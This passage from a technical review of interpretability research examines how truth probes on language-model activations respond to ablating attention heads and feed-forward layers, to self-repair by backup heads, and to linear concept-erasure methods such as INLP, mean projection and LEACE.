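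Removing attention alone lowered the AUC in eight of the nine models, by 0.004 to 0.147, and raised it by 0.011 in Granite-3B. Removing the feed-forward parts raised it in all nine, by 0.053 to 0.211 according to the table, although the accompanying text gives 0.019 as the smallest gain. With those parts removed, the AUC was also 0.015 to 0.062 higher than at the peak, which suggests that attention in these layers was still adding some readable information about truth.

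### Whether the feed-forward parts erase truth

The gain from removing the feed-forward parts is hard to interpret because the axis is a weak kind of probe. The axis could improve even if those parts don't erase truth from the stream, because it follows the largest differences within pairs, which aren't necessarily the most consistent ones. Suppose that in every pair the true sentence is higher than the false one by 1 along the truth direction, and that the feed-forward parts write an unrelated difference of 3 along a perpendicular direction, with a random sign in each pair. The axis will then point along the unrelated direction and have an AUC of about 0.5, even though the truth signal is intact and the difference of means would still find it. Removing the feed-forward parts would bring the axis back to the truth direction without restoring any lost information.

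The AUCs after ablation come from the axis alone, so some of the change in them may not reflect a change in what is decodable. A logistic probe can score much higher than the axis, as it did at the peak of Llama-3.2-1B, where its AUC was 0.831 and the axis's was 0.690. Refitting a logistic probe after each ablation would show how much of what is decodable really changed.

Vicidomini's next experiment partly separates the two possibilities. He removed only the part of the feed-forward output that lies along the truth axis, from one layer at a time after the peak. The AUC on the original axis rose in 17 of 18 tests across six models, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. So the feed-forward parts do write against the axis. But the average gain was only 0.014, and he concludes that this effect doesn't account for most of the decline after the peak.

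Comparing refitted and fixed axes also suggests that ablation does more than remove a component that erases the truth signal. With the feed-forward parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B turned off, the AUC rose from 0.712 to 0.815 with a refitted axis, but only to 0.757 with the axis from the intact model. The fixed axis showed less than half of the gain because the ablation also changed the direction along which truth was easiest to read.

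A gentler ablation gave similar results. In most of these models, the feed-forward parts multiply a set of values by a set of gates that determine how much of each value passes through. Vicidomini replaced either the values or the gates with their average over the two sentences of a pair, which removes the difference between the true and false versions but keeps the activations close to their usual range. Averaging the values raised the AUC by 0.064 to 0.123 in seven models, and averaging the gates raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. Averaging the values had the larger effect in every model except TinyLlama.

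Vicidomini's work is a single-author preprint based on one dataset. An AUC from 250 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.022, so the only unmistakable loss from removing attention is the one in Llama-3.2-3B. Comparing conditions on the same pairs should be somewhat more precise, but Vicidomini didn't estimate by how much. He tested all nine models on the same 250 pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent experiments. Since he zeroed the attention output of whole layers, we can infer little from the results about any individual head.

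### Tracking a probe and the model's answers together

Vicidomini measured the effect of ablation on the readout but not on the model's answers. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked both in eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Its probe predicts whether the model knows the answer to a question, which is related to truth but not the same. The researchers had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a logistic classifier to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model started to answer.

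Teplica and colleagues zeroed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and recorded the model's accuracy $m$ and the probe's average output $p$, on five sets of questions. If the same components produce the answers and the probe's estimate, the two should change together. Their test predicted the loss in accuracy from the change in the probe:

$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat m_{\text{ablated}} = \left|p_{\text{ablated}} - p_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

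This rule explained a median of 33% of the variance in accuracy between ablations. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, it did better than it did with the layers shuffled. The fit ranged from 93% of the variance for Llama 3 8B on the trivia questions to worse than guessing the average in several other cases. Teplica and colleagues also removed random subsets of layers and estimated each layer's contribution by regression. Again, layers that mattered more for the answers tended to matter more for the probe.

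Teplica and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's answers and its uncertainty come from largely the same parts of the network. But general damage to the model could produce much the same pattern. If zeroing an early layer leaves the model unable to produce coherent text, accuracy falls and the last layer's activations change drastically, regardless of what the probe measures. Shuffling the layers doesn't control for this, because some layers are more essential than others for every task. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late feed-forward layer sometimes does this kind of damage.

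One of their own results makes the concern more serious. For Llama 2 13B on one set of exam questions, the probe's balanced accuracy was 50.1%, which is chance. Yet the fit between probe and model accuracy across ablations was among the best in the study, with 84% of the variance explained. The probe's ranking of the questions may still have held some information, but a close fit evidently doesn't require a probe that can distinguish the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

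Teplica and colleagues used the absolute change in the formula because severe ablations sometimes raised the probe's output while the answers got worse. So a frozen probe can indicate more knowledge in a model that has just lost the ability to answer. They never refitted the probe after an ablation, so their results don't show whether the information it originally detected was still there.

### Parts smaller than a layer

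Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, removed much smaller parts of the model. They approximated the feed-forward parts by a sum of sparse learned features, and traced which features contributed to a truthfulness probe's score and which to the model's next word. They then removed three sets of features from Gemma-2-2B, with the probe at layer 14:

| Features removed | Average probe score | Prompts where the next word changed |
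|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 0% |
| Relevant only to the probe | 29.8 | 25% |
| Relevant only to the next word | 41.8 | 100% |
| Relevant to both | 2.9 | 67% |

Most of the truthfulness score depended on features that also mattered for predicting the next word. By contrast, removing the features relevant only to the toxicity probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts uses some of the same mechanisms as generating text.

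Palit and colleagues report the average score of a fixed truthfulness probe, not its AUC. A uniform drop in scores would lower the average but leave the AUC unchanged, so the results don't measure how much worse the probe became at separating true statements from false ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average truthfulness score was only 0.11 before ablation, and no ablation changed it by more than 0.03, so that model provides little evidence. The features are in the feed-forward parts, so the experiment doesn't test attention heads.

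As of October 2026, no published study appears to have removed single heads, or the top few, from GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma and then refitted a truth probe on what was left. Vicidomini suggests studying individual heads in future work. Several other studies come close. Guo and colleagues changed which head their detector read but left the model intact. Choi and colleagues use their Truth Scores to adjust the strength of heads to make the model's answers more faithful to the context.

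*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) removed attention heads and measured the effect on the model's answers. It studied prompts containing examples with wrong labels, which lower the model's accuracy. On one sentiment dataset with half of the labels permuted, removing five heads that attend to such examples closed 89% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and misleading examples, compared with 24% for five random heads. The heads therefore influenced whether the model answered correctly in that setting, but the study did not measure a truth probe, so it doesn't show whether the probe's output would have changed.

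The missing experiment would need a lot of data to detect the loss of one head. In the simple model of overlapping heads from the previous section, suppose that each of a layer's 32 heads has an AUC of 0.8 and that their errors correlate at 0.6. Removing one head then lowers the AUC of their average by less than 0.001. With 250 pairs and a sampling error of 0.022, the experiment could not detect this change, so a null result for any single head would be almost no evidence about whether that head carries truth information.

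## Why a probe can survive the loss of many heads

A truth probe may keep working after a researcher removes many heads for any of three reasons. Several heads may write the same signal into the residual stream in parallel, so the remaining ones still supply it. The removed heads may only have copied a signal that an earlier component had already written. Self-repair in other components may make up for part of the loss.

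### Telling the mechanisms apart

Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish these three explanations, because all of them allow a single removal to do little harm. Joint ablation, which removes several heads together, helps. So does path-frozen ablation, which removes a head while holding a later component at the output it had for the same statement in the intact model, so that the later component can't respond to the removal.

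In this example, a model has a head A and a later head B, and true statements score 1 point higher than false ones on average when the model is intact. The table shows how much of this gap remains after each ablation.

| Mechanism | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel writing: A and B add 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copying: A adds 0.5 and B adds a copy of it | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
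| Self-repair: A adds 1, and B adds 0.8 only if A is missing | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating both heads gives 0 in every row, which shows that the signal depends on the two together but not how they are related. Ablating A while holding B at its intact output helps distinguish the possible relationships. If the heads write in parallel, holding B fixed makes no difference, because B wasn't reacting to A. If B copies A, it reduces the damage, because B keeps adding the old signal. If B would have repaired the loss, it increases the damage by preventing the repair.

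In the copying case, the probe survives if the researcher removes only heads like B, even fifty of them, because what A wrote is still there. If the original signal came from a feed-forward part, it would remain even if the researcher removed every later head. Vicidomini's probe survived the removal of three whole layers for the same reason.

This requires the original signal to be at the position the probe reads. If the probe reads the last token and the signal is at an earlier one, the signal can reach the last token only through the heads that copy it there. Those heads then behave like parallel writers, and removing all of them removes the signal from the last token.

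### The arithmetic of parallel heads

Suppose $m$ heads contribute to a probe's score. Each adds 0.5 more for true statements than for false ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 that is independent of the other heads. The gap between the classes is then $0.5m$, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{m}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The gap measured in standard deviations, $d'$, and the AUC are

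$$d' = \frac{0.5\,m}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.5\sqrt{m}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Now suppose the heads also share some noise. For each statement, the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3, enters every head's contribution, perhaps because the statement has unusual wording. The formula becomes

$$d' = \frac{0.5\,m}{\sqrt{m + 0.09\,m^2}}.$$

| Heads left | AUC, independent noise | AUC, with shared noise |
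|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

With independent noise, removing 4 of the 16 heads lowers the AUC by 0.03, and the probe is still well above chance after losing 12. Shared noise lowers and flattens the curve, so losing 12 heads reduces the AUC by 0.09 instead of 0.16. The curve is flatter because shared errors don't cancel, and their total grows in proportion to the number of heads, as the signal does. With 4 heads, the shared part accounts for 1.44 of a total variance of 5.44, but with 16 it accounts for 23 of 39. Extra heads mostly reduce the independent part, so they help less and less, and no number of them could raise the AUC above 0.88.

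The shared noise in this example makes the errors of two heads correlate at only 0.08, far below the 0.5 to 0.7 estimated earlier from the HaluEval2 scores. If each head still has an AUC of 0.64 but the errors correlate at 0.6, sixteen heads together reach 0.67 and four reach 0.66, so removing twelve of the sixteen would change the AUC very little.

In the same model, removing one of sixteen independent heads lowers the AUC by 0.007. Sixteen such losses add up to 0.11, but removing all sixteen heads lowers the AUC by 0.42, nearly four times as much. This happens because AUC changes slowly when it is high and faster when it is lower, not because any head reacts to the removal of the others. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is therefore weak evidence of self-repair when the measure is AUC or accuracy, although it is commonly read as a sign of it. The gap between the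 class averages avoids this problem because it falls by exactly 0.5 for each head removed.

### Heads removed one at a time and together

According to Kadem and Zheng, single-head ablation can give misleading results because it often relies on the assumption that removing head A has the same effect whether or not head B is present.

The assumption fails for the four heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The "probe" in that study is a test task, not a classifier. A model with 51 million parameters reads a code word in a short text and has to reproduce it when prompted later in the text. Removing the four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.69, while the losses from removing each head alone add up to only 0.37.

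All four heads work in parallel in the model's first layer, so removing one could not have changed what the others did. Each attends strongly to where the code word first appears, which suggests that they write in parallel. Like AUC, accuracy can exaggerate the effect of removing heads together, and later layers may also have compensated when only one head was removed. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, since removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

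How a model spreads a signal over its heads can also depend on chance in training. The study included six training runs of the same architecture, each from a different random starting point. In the run just described, removing all 32 heads of the last two layers hardly affected performance on the task. In another run, removing four heads from those layers cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27. So a result about which heads are redundant may not hold even for another training run of the same architecture.

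Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a larger group of heads in GPT-2 small. He used only the weights to sort the model's heads into communities by how well the directions one head writes match those another reads. He then tested in-context copying by repeating a block of random words and measuring how much better the model predicted the second occurrence. Removing the five heads already known to do this copying destroyed 60.8% of the improvement, while removing the whole 30-head community containing them destroyed 94.7%. Removing random sets of heads matched by layer destroyed a median of 1.9%.

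Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which individually have almost no effect, are redundant. Some of them could instead supply the copying heads with information they need, such as which word came before which. Removing them would then do damage by disrupting the copying heads. Removing the 25 and keeping the five would help distinguish the two explanations. Much of the copying should survive if the 25 write the same information in parallel, but it should fail if they supply a necessary input.

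### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Research on self-repair in language models goes back to a 2023 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it has to continue with "Mary". Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

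*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this case in logits, the raw scores for words before the model turns them into probabilities. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing the three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Unlike accuracy, a margin doesn't flatten near a ceiling, so this excess is better evidence that heads behave differently when others are removed.

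A backup that is inactive until something fails looks like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads instead, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

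In the path-frozen test, holding the backups at their intact outputs after the name movers were removed sharply reduced the margin. This is another reason ranking heads by probe accuracy can miss important ones, since a backup may matter only after the top-ranked heads are gone.

Later work found compensation well beyond this one circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers during factual recall and saw other layers compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to cope with missing pieces. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the model's most likely next word. If an ablation makes that word less likely, these layers may lower its score less, which offsets part of the drop.

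In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda replaced the output of one late head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, then measured how each neuron in the last feed-forward layer responded. The neuron that repaired most of the loss for a given word had usually been lowering that word's score in the intact model, and it lowered the score less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found self-repair to be partial and noisy, and thought it unlikely to have a single mechanism.

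"Truth Probes Under Ablation" attributes part of a probe's ability to survive the loss of many heads to normalisation. Before a model turns the residual stream into word scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a margin of 4 between two word scores, and removing it makes the stream 5% smaller. The division then enlarges the remaining 3.5 to about 3.7, so the margin falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

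This effect does little to help a truth probe survive ablation, because a probe on the residual stream usually reads the vector before the final normalisation. Even if the probe read a normalised stream, multiplying all activations by the same positive number would not change how it ranks the statements, so the AUC would stay the same.

### Compensation in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation on the same name task into its parts. The deficit $D$ is what the removed heads contributed directly to the margin, and the harm $H$ is how far the margin actually fell:

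$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the right name and lower it less when the signal is weaker. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward parts, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten heads of GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the margin, 0.97 logits of the deficit didn't reach the output. Of this, $B$ accounted for 0.51, $R$ for 0.32 and $N$ for the remaining 0.14.

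They then removed similar deficits from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In further runs, they kept the intact outputs of the heads that had responded most, first excluding the copy-suppression heads and then including them. All figures are in logits, and a negative harm means the margin rose.

| Model | Deficit | Harm | Harm with backups held | Harm with backups and suppression held |
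|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A model can use heads whose removal does no harm, because other heads can make up for the loss. Removing the heads did no harm in the three smallest models, but when the responding heads were held fixed in Pythia-410M, almost the whole deficit reached the output. At 12 billion parameters, about two thirds of the deficit reached the output even when the other components were free to respond.

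The harm in Pythia-2.8B with both groups held is twice the deficit. The deficit includes only the removed heads' direct contribution, so those heads must also have supported the margin through later components. Holding the compensating heads in place probably exposed this indirect loss, which their response would otherwise have masked.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models compensate more because they have more suppression to release. Copy suppression amounted to about 25% of the margin in Pythia-410M and about 5% in Pythia-12B. In the four smaller models, the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, so later heads may be correcting an overshoot. Each size has only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. Still, most of the models in the truth-probe ablations are in the size range where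 compensation on this task was strongest.

An output measure can stay the same for reasons other than compensation. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed nine heads from the first four layers of Pythia-1B. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 5.955 to 6.005, but the logit of the correct word dropped from 12.19 to 9.19 and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. Xu interprets this as downstream redundancy, in which later layers partly reconstruct what the heads had supplied.

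The figures support a simpler explanation, that the ablation lowered the logits of the correct word and its competitors by nearly the same amount and so hardly changed the loss. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, minus the logit of the correct word. The averages imply that the first term fell by about 2.95, from 18.15 to 15.20, while the logit of the correct word fell by 3.00. Redundancy may still play a part, but a drop in one logit doesn't show it. A margin between two answers, like the one Gupta and colleagues used, cancels any shift common to both.

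### Repair without a reaction

Only one of the 2026 compensation studies used a truth task. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted, and kept only the pairs each model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

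One or two feed-forward neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin. To see how later components respond to the core, they changed its value gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the core's own value for the statement, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the margin was close to a straight line:

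$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes that signal in the intact model. Suppose the core adds 2 to the margin at $\lambda = 1$ and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core adds. Removing the core's signal removes both the 2 and the counterweight's −1, so the margin falls by only 1. The counterweight has no signal left to oppose, although the smaller drop can look like repair.

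A component that switched on only after a failure would follow a bent line, flat at first and then rising. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three doses, and these lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Those proportions don't describe the models as a whole, because they considered only components whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

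They take this to mean that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there. The anti-erasure neurons and the copy-suppression heads fit that description, but the backup name movers fit it less clearly. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit follow a straight line with a negative slope, but three do not. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant and found that removing them one at a time from the intact model revealed little. Both kinds of response may exist. Removing only the later component from an intact model can help distinguish them, since this should raise the margin if the component is a counterweight and leave it unchanged if it is a dormant backup.

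The dose scale also shows that deleting a neuron can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes both verdicts towards "false", because 0 is even further below the midpoint than the false statement's own value. This gives the true statement a dose of −2 and the false statement a dose of 2, which strengthens the false statement's correct verdict. A researcher who tested only true statements would therefore overestimate the neuron's importance.

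Vicidomini's feed-forward parts write slightly against the truth axis after its peak, and they may be counterweights of this kind. If their opposition shrinks along with the truth signal, removing heads that write the signal would lower a later probe's score by less than those heads had contributed. The effect would probably be small, since removing the opposition directly raised the AUC only slightly.

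### Why redundancy does not rule out use

Most of this evidence comes from tasks unrelated to truth: copying random words, retrieving a code and choosing between two names. Ahmad and colleagues studied verdicts on factual statements, but they measured the model's answer and did not fit a truth probe. The logic of single, joint and path-frozen ablation carries over to truth probes because it depends only on the additive residual stream and the order of the layers. The amounts of compensation measured on these tasks do not carry over, so Pythia-410M's full recovery from losing its name-retrieval heads is weak evidence of how well it would recover from losing heads that carry truth.

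Repair helps a probe only if it happens between the removed head and the layer the probe reads, while repair anywhere after the head can help the model's answer. Much of the known repair happens late in the network, as with the neurons in the last layer of Pythia-160M. So after an ablation, a probe in the middle layers could fail while the model's answers stay the same. Later components may have made up for the lost information, so this result wouldn't show that the model ignores what the removed heads carried.

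A probe's survival is just as ambiguous, since it is no evidence for or against the model using what the probe reads. In the sixteen-head model with independent noise, the probe reads a sum over the heads, and removing four heads lowers the AUC of that sum from 0.92 to 0.89. The probe's AUC falls by the same amount whether the later layers work out the answer from the sum or ignore it. If they use the sum, they are affected by the same drop, and the model uses all sixteen heads although it can do without any one of them. The two cases differ only in what happens to the model's answer when a researcher changes the sum itself.

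## Removing a direction from the activations

Instead of removing heads, a researcher can leave them all in place and edit the residual stream by projecting out the direction that a truth probe uses. This seems like a more direct test, since the number of heads that wrote the signal shouldn't matter. However, removing the direction that best separates true from false statements usually leaves them separable, and a probe refitted after the edit often works nearly as well as before.

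### Two copies, and a signal written once

In Jiang's two-copy example from earlier, $h = (y, y)$, a new probe can still read $y$ after the researcher projects out the first coordinate. The same happens with almost every other accurate probe. Any weights $(a, b)$ with $a + b > 0$ classify every statement correctly, and projecting them out gives

$$h' = y\,\frac{b-a}{a^2+b^2}\,(b, -a).$$

This is zero only if $a = b$. So removing the direction $(1, 1)$ eliminates both copies at once, but removing the direction of any other accurate probe leaves $y$ fully decodable.

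The fitting procedure can determine which of these probes the researcher gets. The usual penalty on large weights favours $(1, 1)$ here. But suppose one copy is larger, $h = (2y, y)$, and the researcher divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, as is common. The rescaled activation is $(y, y)$, and the probe weights both coordinates equally. In the original units those weights are $(\tfrac12, 1)$, and projecting them out leaves $(1.2y, -0.6y)$, from which $y$ can still be fully recovered. Without the rescaling, the penalised fit would have given $(2, 1)$, and projecting that out would have removed $y$ completely.

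A refitted probe can also succeed when the model has written the signal only once. Let

$$h = \tfrac{y}{2}\,\delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \delta = (1,\ 0.1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The class means differ by $\delta$. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its noise variance, which gives $1/1 = 1$ and $0.1/0.01 = 10$, so $w = (1, 10)$. The average scores of the two classes are then $w \cdot \delta = 2$ apart, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.01} = \sqrt{2}$. This is a gap of 1.41 standard deviations, or an AUC of $\Phi(1) = 0.84$.

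| Direction removed | Direction that remains | Gap in standard deviations | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Probe weights, $(1, 10)$ | $(10, -1)$ | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference, $(1, 0.1)$ | $(0.1, -1)$ | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe puts most of its weight on the second coordinate because that coordinate has so little noise, although nearly all of the distance between the class means lies along the first. Its direction is 79 degrees from the mean difference, so projecting that direction out leaves 98% of the distance between the means. A probe still reaches an AUC of 0.76 after the projection because of this angle, even though the activations contain no second copy of the feature.

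### Why equal means are enough

The result in the last row of the table holds in general. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection, which projects out the difference of the class means, $\delta$. This makes the two means equal, because it removes all of $\delta$. Projecting out any other single direction leaves part of the difference.

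Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal means are exactly what linear erasure requires. Let $z$ be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, let $s = w \cdot h + b$ be the score of any linear predictor, and let $L(s, z)$ be a loss that is convex in the score, as the logistic loss is. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so within each class

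$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s, z) \mid z\big] \;\ge\; L\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z],\, z\big) = L\big(w\cdot\mu_z + b,\ z\big) = L\big(w\cdot\mu + b,\ z\big).$$

The last step uses the assumption that both class means $\mu_z$ equal the overall mean $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every statement the same score, $w \cdot \mu + b$. Averaging over the two classes shows that no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

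The converse follows from the logistic loss. The best constant predictor assigns every statement the probability $\pi$, the share of true statements. There, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is $-\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$. If the means differ, a small step along $\delta$ lowers the loss, so the label is still linearly decodable.

Many edits make the means equal, and Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes it simplifies to

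$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit measures each statement's score with the best probe's weights and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the worked example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, it moves the activations by an average squared distance of 0.76, compared with 1.24 for mean projection. Both edits reduce every refitted linear probe to a constant.

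### What equal means leave behind

The guarantee covers only the statements used to compute the means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimally fitted logistic probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these statements by construction, which reveals nothing about new data. A meaningful check needs separate statements for computing the means, fitting the new probe and testing it. If the researcher computes the means on all the statements and splits them only afterwards, any difference between the class means in the training part comes with an opposite difference in the test part. The refitted probe will then tend to rank the test statements backwards, and its AUC may fall below 0.5.

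Equal means also don't force every linear score to an AUC of 0.5. Suppose every true statement scores 0, nine in ten false statements score −1, and the rest score 9. Both classes average 0, yet a true statement outranks a false one 90% of the time, and a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. The theorem still holds, because a convex loss penalises the rare large errors so heavily that no linear predictor beats a constant, but accuracy and AUC are not convex losses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note this sensitivity to outliers and describe a version that replaces the mean with a multidimensional median. They recommend the mean because the median takes too much computation in high dimensions.

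Nonlinear probes are a more serious limitation. If true statements lie at $+1$ and $-1$ equally often on some coordinate and false ones lie at 0, the two classes have the same mean, but a probe that squares the coordinate separates them perfectly. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean projection, a nonlinear classifier reached 81.6%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data are generated.

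Finally, a label can be linearly erased overall and still be decodable within groups. If the mean difference between true and false statements about cities were the opposite of the one for arithmetic, the two would cancel in a balanced mixture, but a probe for either subject alone would still work. He et al. found this kind of leakage in image representations. In all four image models they tested on photographs of faces, they could still detect an erased attribute among pictures that shared another attribute.

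### Iterative nullspace projection

Before mean projection, the standard way to erase a label was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
2. Project its weights out of every activation.
3. Fit a new classifier on the edited activations and project out its weights too.
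4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine all the removed directions, which are perpendicular to each other, into a single projection.

INLP needs many steps because each classifier picks a direction that separates the classes well but leaves most of the mean difference behind, as the second worked example shows. If we add a third coordinate to that example, with a mean difference of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the best probe has an AUC of 0.89. A refitted probe reaches 0.84 after one step of INLP, 0.76 after two, and 0.50 only after the third, when no dimensions are left. Mean projection brings the AUC to 0.50 in one step and keeps two dimensions.

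In an idealised case where the noise is normal and the same for both classes, and each classifier is optimal, INLP needs as many steps as there are different variances among the independent noise directions that carry part of the mean difference. If all the variances are equal, the optimal classifier points along the mean difference and one step is enough. Real activations have thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, so dozens of steps are unsurprising even for a signal that the model wrote once.

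The number of projections a method needs to erase information does not measure how many copies of that information exist. In their gender experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues chose the "male" and "female" words by how far each word's vector lay along the line from "she" to "he", so a single direction determined the label. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP still needs 10 to 15 projections to erase the gender information, while mean projection needs one.

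The extra projections can do harm. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use features correlated with its target, even if the target's own features would classify every example perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. A truth probe could come to use familiarity in this way if the false statements that were hardest to classify were also the least familiar. Projecting out the probe's weights would then remove some of the information about familiarity and mix the rest with information about truth.

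In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, INLP removed more of the main task's features when the target feature was more strongly correlated with that task. Eventually, accuracy on the main task fell to chance. INLP can therefore reduce task accuracy by removing features other than the one the researcher targeted.

### Erasing a property while the model runs

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test what information a model relies on. They removed a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version shown here, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and the intact model scored about 94%.

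| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad word classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The first row can only be interpreted by comparison with the random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage as removing grammatical relations. The result for word classes is much clearer. The ends of phrases were decodable (always guessing the most common class would score 58.5%), but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used it in an earlier layer.

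They also ran a less common check, in which they gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs after the erasure and retrained its output stage. For most properties the accuracy recovered, which suggests that losing the property could explain the damage. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the word-class experiment on BERT and found that INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property. Their own method erased it by removing 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while their method had mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

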